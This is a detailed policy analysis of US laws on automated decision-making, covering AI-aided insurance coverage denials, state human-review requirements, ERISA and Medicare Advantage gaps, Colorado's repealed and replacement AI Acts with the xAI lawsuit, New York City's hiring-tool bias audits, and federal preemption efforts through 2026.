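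No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed several claims because Medicare law preempted them, but let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

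The federal health department's inspector general has made findings about naviHealth, though not about nH Predict. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did their own reviews and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

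Across all the insurers in the review, patients or their doctors appealed only 18 percent of denials. At that rate, 1,000 requests to naviHealth would lead to 140 denials and about 25 appeals, of which patients would win about 24. Some of the 115 unappealed denials would probably be wrong too, but the 97 percent figure cannot be applied to them because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

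The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, pointed to naviHealth's use of AI when it discussed these figures. However, the inspector general's summary does not mention AI, and the figures cover admissions, whereas the target STAT reported concerned the length of stays. The figures show a serious problem with naviHealth's denials but do not establish that software caused it.

### What the state laws require

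California passed the first of the recent state laws, SB 1120, in 2024. The California Medical Association, a doctors' group, sponsored the bill, and the state senate passed it 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). The law requires software to rely on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and a qualified professional must make the final decision on medical necessity, as Fenwick explains in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The law also applies to the state's Medicaid managed care plans, as long as it does not endanger their federal funding, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

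Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, and seven more states passed laws in 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states that now have rules on AI in coverage decisions.

| State | Who must decide a denial | What software may do alone | What the insurer must disclose | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed doctor or other qualified professional | Approve, but not deny, delay or modify care | Its use of AI, in its written policies | One of two state departments, depending on the plan |
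| Arizona | A medical director licensed in the state | Approve, or recommend a denial | The reason for a denial | Insurance regulator |
| Maryland | A health professional | Assist, but not replace professional judgment | Whether it used AI in adverse decisions, every quarter | Insurance commissioner, who can audit the software |
| Texas | A person | Approve, but not make an adverse decision | The system, if the commissioner asks to inspect it | Insurance commissioner |
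| Iowa | A clinical peer or other qualified reviewer | Conduct the first review, but not deny, delay or downgrade care | The reason for a denial, but nothing about AI | Insurance regulator |
| Washington | A licensed doctor or other health professional | Approve, but not deny, delay or modify care | The reviewer's credentials, and the yearly share of denials that AI aided | Insurance commissioner, who can audit the software |

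The laws share their main rule, that software alone may not deny care as medically unnecessary. Digital Health Insights (2026) found more similarities than differences between Republican Texas's approach and Democratic Maryland's. The state laws differ more on disclosure, so an insurer could use much the same review process in all six states but would have to prepare different reports.

States seem to have reached this agreement by borrowing from one another. It did not come from an NAIC model law, and the model bulletin does not require a human to make denials. Maryland bars software from relying on group data instead of the patient's own history, according to the American Medical Association, and California has a very similar rule. Arizona's 2025 law says a medical director may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source", as Digital Health Insights reported, and Utah used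 the same phrase a year later. Doctors' groups also promoted such laws. They know the problem firsthand, but they also have a financial interest because denials can leave doctors unpaid.

Daniel Schwarcz, the law professor who criticized the NAIC's power over state law, says most of the bills he has seen require a person to sign off but define that duty loosely, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. A doctor who accepts the software's recommendation after a 30-second glance might satisfy a law that only bans AI as the "sole basis" for denial. Washington's law is harder to satisfy this way. It requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

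Most of these laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity. If software rejects a claim because the plan excludes the service, the insurer may not need to involve a clinician.

### Three patients, one program

Suppose three people in Washington State each break a hip. A baker buys her own insurance, a warehouse worker is covered by a national retailer that pays its employees' medical bills itself, and a retired teacher has a Medicare Advantage plan. Each patient's doctor requests three weeks in a skilled nursing facility. One company reviews all three requests, and its software recommends denying them because most similar patients go home.

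| | Baker | Warehouse worker | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of plan | State-regulated insurance | Self-funded employer plan | Medicare Advantage |
| Does Washington's AI law apply? | Yes | No | No |
| Federal rule specifically on AI | None | None | Software must consider individual circumstances |
| Must a health professional review the first denial? | Yes, under state law | No explicit federal rule | Yes, under federal rules |
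| Review outside the plan | If she requests it | If he requests it | Automatic if the plan rejects her appeal |

Washington's law protects the baker. A licensed professional has to review her case, the insurer has to give her the reviewer's credentials, and the insurance commissioner can audit the software.

The warehouse worker's plan falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits. ERISA lets states regulate the insurance that employers buy but bars them from treating an employer's self-funded plan as an insurer. The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not give states authority over self-funded plans, because ERISA itself specifies how far state insurance law applies. Illinois's 2026 law on automated cuts to doctors' billing codes excludes self-insured ERISA plans, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*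 (2026).

ERISA gives the worker some protection. His plan must provide a "full and fair" review of his claim, and those who run it must act in members' interests. On appeal, the plan has to consult a health professional if the denial involved medical judgment. But KFF notes that federal officials have not explained what a full and fair review means when a plan uses AI. The general standard still has some force. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without checking each one, and the case ended in a settlement that compensated members, though the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

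Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. If the company in the example signed the pledge, the worker might get the same review as the baker, but under company policy rather than as a right under Washington's law.

Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws on those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Unlike the worker, the retired teacher has a federal rule on AI that replaces the state's. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, her plan cannot use software that ignores her individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review the denial. In 2024, the government also proposed rules on bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

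The worker's situation is very common. Employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65, and 71 percent of covered workers are in self-funded plans, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). If the same share applies to their families, about 111 million people are in self-funded plans and 46 million in plans that buy insurance. The 111 million somewhat overstates the number in ERISA plans, because the survey includes public employers, whose plans ERISA generally does not cover. Medicare Advantage had about 35 million members in 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. In 2024 it covered 54 percent of eligible Medicare beneficiaries, according to KFF.

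The number of people with state-regulated coverage is harder to establish. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* counts about 90 million people in Medicaid, state workers' plans and marketplace policies. It treats all employer coverage as outside state authority, so its count omits the roughly 46 million people whose employers buy coverage from an insurer.

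### Employers' case for one set of rules

Employers value ERISA because it lets a company with workers in many states offer them the same benefits (Center Forward, 2025). The retailer in the example might have 40,000 employees in thirty states. Without ERISA, it could need thirty versions of its plan, and two employees with the same job and pay could have different coverage because they live in different states. A self-funded employer also pays claims itself, so money it spends on compliance can't go to benefits or wages.

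The argument is strong for rules about which treatments a plan must cover. It is weaker for rules about who reviews a denial, because the states mostly agree on those, and one careful process would satisfy many of them. It also does not justify leaving employer plans without a specific rule on AI. The Labor Department could require a health professional to review every clinical denial, as Medicare does, and the retailer would still have one set of rules.

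Sonnichsen and colleagues warn that a federal moratorium on state AI rules would create "regulatory gaps". Medicare Advantage and ERISA show that the result depends on what Congress or a federal agency puts in place of state law. The teacher and the worker both lost Washington's protection, and the federal requirements that apply instead are uniform across the country. The teacher got a federal rule on the same problem, while the worker got a general standard that nobody has adapted to AI.

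A gap in state authority can also grow after Congress creates it. *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (Roosevelt Forward, 2025) reports that about 6 percent of plans were self-funded in 1974, and argues that ERISA also limits the damages patients can win. That figure counts plans, while KFF's 71 percent counts workers, so the two are not directly comparable, but self-funding has become far more common. KFF's share of covered workers in self-funded plans rose to 71 percent from 67 percent in 2025.

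Small employers can self-fund through level-funded plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large claims. These plans enroll 38 percent of covered workers at firms with 10 to 199 workers. A firm may choose one mainly to save money, but it can also put workers beyond the reach of state rules while an insurer still bears much of the risk. Life insurers' captives relied on a similar separation between the business and the rules that applied to it.

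### Whether the laws changed denials

No published study appears to show that any state's AI law has changed how often insurers deny care or patients appeal. Most of the laws are too new to evaluate, and the available data are not suited to measuring their effects.

In 2026, the federal government required many insurers to publish denial rates for the first time. For 2025, large insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14 percent in Medicaid managed care and 18 percent in the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The marketplace figures leave out states that run their own marketplaces, including California, Maryland and Washington. Some insurers reported only national averages, and no public data exist for private employers' self-funded plans. Because of these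 gaps, nobody can use the figures to compare the baker's chances of a denial with the warehouse worker's.

Medicare Advantage's rule on algorithms took effect in 2024. Patients appealed 11.5 percent of denials that year, compared with 11.7 percent in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials, down from 83.2 percent in 2022. The rule had no obvious effect on either figure, although it may have offset the effects of growing AI use.

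Washington State's new reports on AI-aided denials will help only a little in judging whether AI harms patients. Suppose an insurer denies 1,500 requests every year, and the share of denials aided by AI rises from 20 to 60 percent. Patients may be no worse off, since the number of denials has not changed. The state would also need to know how often patients win appeals against denials made with and without AI, and how many never appeal.

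Massachusetts has collected more useful data, though not specifically about AI. In 2025 it required insurers to report counts of prior authorization requests by type of service. The state found that insurers approved most requests for some services, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. It then barred them from requiring prior authorization for many of those services within their networks, which prevents wrongful denials at that stage, whether by software or a hurried doctor. But the state collected the data only from plans that buy insurance, so a Massachusetts worker in a self-funded plan may still need prior authorization.

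## State laws on automated decisions outside insurance

State insurance regulators share draft texts, data and examination questions through the NAIC. Many agencies regulate employers, lenders and landlords, and no equivalent body drafts AI rules for all of them or reviews how well states enforce those rules. Colorado tried to cover nearly all of these fields with one law, then repealed it before any company had to comply.

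### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). It required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful effects on a protected group as well as deliberate mistreatment.

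Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, based on what a careful company would have done. The Act presumed that a company had met this standard if it carried out specific duties. A company that used a high-risk system needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment, and it had to repeat the assessment every year and after any major change to the system. The assessment described the system's purpose, its data, its known risks of discrimination and what the company had done about them. If the company discovered that the system had discriminated, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

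Under the 2024 Act, a large Denver landlord that bought a program to score rental applicants would have had to check whether the program created a risk of discrimination and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. The Act set no numerical threshold, so two careful landlords could have reached different conclusions about the same gap between groups. Companies objected to this uncertainty and to the cost of the assessments. Supporters answered that renters cannot detect discrimination by software they never see, so someone with access to the software has to look for it.

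Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before its start date of February 1, 2026. They could not agree on revisions, and in August 2025 they postponed the start to June 30, 2026, without changing the duties it imposed.

### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). It said the Act would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the definition of algorithmic discrimination left out discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's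 *xAI v. Weiser*.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, four months after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government intervene in equal protection cases that the U.S. attorney general certifies as important. The department argued that the law against discrimination would cause companies to discriminate, because a company that found racial disparities in a system's results and feared liability for them would adjust the system until the disparities disappeared.

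That argument has some force, because equalizing results might be the cheapest way for a company to show that it had taken care. But the Act did not require equal results, and the Denver landlord could instead have removed an unreliable variable from the program, which would not involve treating any applicant differently by race. The exception for diversity programs would have been harder for Colorado to defend. The claim about interstate commerce looks weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a California law on pork sales was not unconstitutional merely because it affected farms in other states. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

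On May 14, less than seven weeks before the 2024 Act was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The rewrite was already under way before the lawsuit, though the suit may have hurried legislators. In March, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) had proposed repealing and reenacting the same part of Colorado's statutes. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the draft included three-year record-keeping and a combined notice for credit decisions. Both are in the final law.

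### What the 2026 Act requires

Colorado's new law drops the AI Act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026). It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations used in decisions about people. It applies to decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

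A company has duties only if the software "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the software's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. Marketing and fraud prevention do not count, and neither do spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

| | 2024 Act, repealed | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | No new duty, but older discrimination laws still apply |
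| Assessment | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Notice before a decision | The system's use and purpose, with a description of it | The use of ADMT and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons and the system's contribution | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; on request, details of the system and data |
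| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Three years | Three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Developers also have to give their customers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits, and tell them about significant updates.

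The new law works best when the software relies on an incorrect fact. Suppose the Denver landlord's program rejects a renter because it confuses her with someone of the same name who was once evicted. The landlord has to explain the program's role and, if the renter asks, tell her its name, its developer and where it got its data. She can then have the eviction record corrected and ask for a person to reconsider. That person must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision and look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the score. This is much stricter than the state health insurance laws that only bar AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial. But the landlord has 30 days to send the explanation, and the apartment may be rented to someone else by then.

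Suppose the renter's record is accurate but the program scores Black renters too low. She has no right to have a score corrected, so she would have to sue under an older discrimination law. The 2026 Act would help her a little, because it confirms that the program's developer can be liable along with the landlord. It also voids most contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer could not shift the whole cost onto a small landlord. But she would first need evidence that the program treated other Black renters the same way. The 2024 Act would have required the landlord to look for that evidence, while the 2026 Act leaves the search to her.

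### The clause on insurers and other exemptions

Summaries of the new law do not always match its text. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, whether or not the attorney general has finished the rules, but Davis Polk, for example, described the start date as conditional on their completion.

Several of the exemptions are also narrower than they sound. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires instead of sending a second one, but only if that notice also meets the Act's own requirements, including explaining the software's role. Hospitals, health plans and others that the federal health privacy law covers are exempt from most of the Act, except when they make decisions about their own workers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and they remain liable for discrimination under other laws.

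The exemption for insurers is broader than a typical deemed-compliance provision, which treats obedience to one set of rules as obedience to another. Insurers that "are subject to" Senate Bill 21-169, the 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, "are in compliance" with the general Act when they practice insurance, even if they violate the 2021 law. The Division of Insurance can penalize that violation, but the attorney general cannot use the general Act against the insurer.

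The auto insurer in the earlier examples would therefore answer to two regulators in Colorado. If it charges a driver more because of a credit score, the Division's rules apply, and the driver has no right to a human review under the general Act. If it uses software to reject an applicant for a claims adjuster job, the applicant has all the rights in the Act, because the clause does not cover employment.

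Having one expert regulator for insurance makes sense and spares insurers from explaining the same price under two sets of rules, but the arrangement depends on that regulator having rules in place. The Division's governance regulation does not cover home insurance, so a home insurer complies with the general Act by being subject to a law whose detailed rules have not been extended to it. The 2026 Act allows but does not require the insurance commissioner to write new rules on notices to consumers.

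An insurer that the 2021 law does not cover, such as one that sells only title insurance, must send customers the explanation of an adverse decision. The clause does not make clear whether those customers can also demand human review.

### Colorado's rules and the limits on enforcement

The Colorado attorney general's office must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. It filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft also extended duties to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back, and set standards for determining when software materially influences a decision. The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

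Business groups mainly wanted more time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that the rules' duties start at least twelve months after the final text appears. The attorney general's office had kept the January start date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that the promise was not binding and that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. Technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Three consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

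Crenshaw is right that companies may have only a few weeks with the final text, and a cost estimate would be useful. But the main duties have been public since May, and a company that makes an honest mistake will usually have 60 days to correct it.

A federal court order gives companies more protection than either of these. In April, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser agreed to pause the case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) approved the terms. Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement action over violations of the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session, which includes the 2026 Act. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final rules, and the docket showed none as of mid-November.

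If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the court then ruled on April 1, Weiser could never act on a violation that happened on or before April 15. The order also covers parties other than xAI, so the Denver landlord would benefit too. But it rests on an agreement, not on a finding that either law is unconstitutional.

The suit may be harder to continue. The new law omits the duty of reasonable care and the exception for diversity programs that were central to both xAI's complaint and the government's. It also excludes chatbots that are not marketed for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid them. If Grok qualifies, xAI may struggle to show that the law harms it.

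The state has also budgeted little for enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one employee. Starting in January 2028, the office must report how many enforcement actions it filed and how many companies it gave time to fix a violation. That duty expires on January 1, 2030, along with the 60-day grace period, so legislators can count on only two reports.

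The reports will not show whether people got fairer decisions. If landlords' software rejected 10,000 renters in a year, 300 of them asked for a human review and 90 won, the 30 percent reversal rate would suggest that the software makes many mistakes. But the law does not require landlords to report these figures or the state to collect them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

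For tools that select candidates, the audit divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. The result is called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 200 of 400 White applicants (50 percent) and 70 of 200 Black applicants (35 percent), the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. A long-standing federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.70 figure and keep using the tool, though applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

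The city's rules also define covered tools narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a manager gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent, the employer does not need an audit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied how employers responded. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices about the tools.

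The study could not establish how many of the others broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have decided that their software did not carry enough weight for the law to apply. Employers make that judgment themselves, and outsiders cannot check it from a website. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that an employer was violating the law or that the law did not apply. Employers with poor results also had a reason to decide they were exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than the typical ones.

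In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

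These were only potential violations, but the difference between one and 17 suggests that the department was not looking very hard, or did not know what to look for. Relying on complaints was also unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice would have no reason to suspect that software was involved. Colorado's law could have the same weakness. The explanation it requires after an adverse decision would give people more to complain about, but a company that ignores the law will not send one.

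### Illinois, California and Texas

Three other states have rules on hiring software that take effect between October 2025 and January 2027. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026. California's Civil Rights Council wrote regulations that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. California also has privacy regulations on automated decisions that take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). In 2025 Texas passed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which covers AI in general.

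| Law | Covered systems | Legal test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI used in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Discriminatory effect; employers must also give notice | Complaint to the state's human rights department, which can lead to a lawsuit |
| California civil rights rules | Systems that make employment decisions or help people make them | Discriminatory intent or effect; bias testing can serve as evidence | Complaint to the state's civil rights department, or a private lawsuit |
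| California privacy rules | Systems that decide without real human involvement | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Enforcement by the state |
| Texas | AI systems in general | Intent to discriminate; an unequal effect is not enough | Enforcement by the attorney general, after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose a warehouse company uses the same hiring program in Illinois, California and Texas. A manager gives the program's score 40 percent of the weight, as in the New York example, and the program has an impact ratio of 0.70 for Black applicants, which nobody at the company intended. In Illinois or California, a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination case, and the company would probably have to show that the score predicts how well people do the job. In Texas, the attorney general would need evidence that the company meant to discriminate,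 and the applicant could not sue under the AI law.

California's privacy rules would not apply to the company if its manager knows how to interpret the score, considers the other evidence and can change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid those rules by adding a capable reviewer, which may be a good result if the review is real. The company would still have duties in Colorado, because a score with 40 percent of the weight is more than a minor factor.

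Zweifel-Keegan notes other differences between the two states. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. California requires a detailed notice before a business uses the software, and Colorado requires most of the detail after an adverse decision. One careful process could probably satisfy both states, but a company would need to prepare two sets of documents.

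States could agree on much of this without settling what counts as discrimination. Texas and Illinois, for example, could use the same definition of a covered system or the same record of how a program was tested. Whether discrimination should depend on intent or effect is a question of values, like whether insurers should charge women more for long-term care coverage.

### What states learned

Colorado repealed the 2024 Act before it took effect, so no company had to complete an impact assessment under it. Nobody found out how much the assessments would have cost, how often they would have uncovered discrimination, or whether companies would have fixed what they found. Some companies predicted a heavy burden and some advocates predicted fairer decisions, and both could still be right.

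New York's law did produce evidence, mostly because employers had to post their audits where anyone could count them. Other governments now have good reason not to let employers decide privately whether a rule applies to them, and not to wait for complaints. Colorado's October draft includes a presumption about when software materially influences a decision, which could make it harder for companies to exempt themselves, though Crenshaw wants the presumption narrowed. But New York's experience provides little evidence on whether audits make hiring fairer. Testing that would require comparing who got jobs before and after the law, or with and without an audit.

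Defenders of Colorado's process could reply that lawmakers also learn from drafting and negotiation. The 2026 Act provides some evidence for this. It avoids duplicate notices for lenders, defines meaningful human review and divides responsibility between developers and their customers. Negotiators could find the problems these provisions address by comparing the bill with other laws and asking companies how they work.

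Other states also reacted to the 2024 Act before it could apply. A Texas legislator introduced a bill with similar duties in December 2024, but the legislature passed the much narrower law based on intent. Virginia's legislature passed a bill resembling Colorado's in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. These states may have learned how much political opposition such a law provokes, but that is not evidence about discrimination.

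The way to find out how many biased programs an assessment would catch is to assess some programs, not to negotiate. Colorado could have tried this on a small scale by requiring assessments from only large landlords and employers for two years, paying for independent checks on a sample, and publishing the combined results and costs. Legislators would then have had some evidence when they decided whether to keep the requirement.

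## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws, 2025–2026

While Colorado's legislators were rewriting their AI law, Congress and the White House were debating whether states should have such laws. Supporters of preemption tried to use a budget bill in the spring of 2025 and a defense bill that autumn, and President Trump then issued an executive order. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals. Over those 19 months, the debate moved away from consequential decisions. The first proposal would have stopped states from regulating insurers' pricing models, while the latest bills concern the few companies that build the most powerful AI.

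### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without putting a federal rule in their place.

The section had exceptions. One let a state enforce a general law against AI if the law treated other models and systems that did comparable work in the same way. A critique posted by the Senate Commerce Committee objected that the bill defined AI so broadly that no other models or systems were left for comparison. It warned that states could not have stopped lenders from using discriminatory credit scores. The critique probably went too far in calling state usury laws "powerless", because a cap on interest applies to a loan however the lender chose the borrower. But its point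 about the definition is sound, and the NAIC had made the same complaint about insurers' spreadsheets.

In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal funding, and Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions. Blackburn then turned against the compromise. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, she said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

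Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection of a decade-long ban but also sees persistent pressure to centralize authority. The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption, since Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Trump next urged Congress to include a block on state AI laws in the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud. In December 2025, Republican leaders left the block out of the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

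Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Since a president cannot displace state law by order alone, he gave federal agencies four tasks:

1. The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
3. States on the list were to lose access to some of the money left over from a $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
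4. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make a model alter truthful outputs.

Each task depends on legal authority that existed before the order. The task force needs a legal ground for every suit. When the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, it relied on equal protection. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows.

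The order could still change state policy without a court ruling. Suppose a state expects $60 million in leftover broadband money and has just passed a law on hiring software. Its governor might ask legislators to weaken the law rather than litigate for two years over whether the federal government can withhold the money.

### Whether McCarran-Ferguson applies to an executive order

Lawyers disagree about whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act affects Trump's order. Section 2(b), the source of reverse preemption, limits how courts may read an "Act of Congress". On a narrow reading, the section does not apply to the order because an executive order is not an act of Congress. State insurance laws are then safe from the order only because an executive order cannot preempt any state law. On a broader reading, the order takes effect through the statutes that agencies use to carry it out, and section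 2(b) applies to each statute.

Both readings lead to the same conclusion about the order itself, but the broader one is more useful because it also covers what agencies do next. A disclosure standard adopted by the Federal Communications Commission could not displace a Virginia insurance statute, because it would have to rely on communications law, which does not specifically relate to insurance. The Federal Trade Commission would have even less power to displace one, because McCarran-Ferguson lets the commission's statute apply to insurance only where state law does not regulate the business.

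The order named interference with interstate commerce as one ground for challenging state laws. McCarran-Ferguson removes most of that argument for insurance, but it does not protect states from other constitutional claims. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Alabama could not justify taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily by a wish to favor local ones, because that purpose violated equal protection. The Justice Department could therefore make its equal protection argument against Colorado's insurance law too.

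Conditions on federal grants avoid McCarran-Ferguson. If Virginia promised not to enforce an insurance rule in exchange for federal money, no federal law would displace the rule, so the state would have no preemption to reverse.

### The White House framework and the June draft

The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development or unduly burdening the use of AI. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep control over zoning for AI infrastructure and over their own use of AI, such as in policing and schools. The White House wanted to replace burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. How much insurance regulation would survive depends on what counts as an undue burden. An insurer could argue that yearly bias tests are an undue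 burden, while a regulator could defend them as ordinary consumer protection.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would preempt only state laws written specifically for AI development, and only for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development means whatever a developer does or directs before the model is deployed.

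This definition depends partly on timing. If Virginia required the auto insurer in the earlier examples to test its pricing model for bias the day before using it, a court might call that a rule on development, while the same test a day later would be a rule on use. The difference matters because regulators usually want to find a biased model before an insurer uses it to set premiums.

In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and hire licensed outside evaluators. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), most companies that only use AI would have no duties under these provisions. The draft therefore contained no federal rule on insurance prices, hiring or loans to replace state rules.

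The draft drew opposition from several directions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, said it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Advocacy groups in Trahan's home state, including the Disability Law Center, asked her to reconsider (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier AI (the most advanced general models), but advised Congress not to pass it as written and wanted narrower preemption with stronger federal powers.

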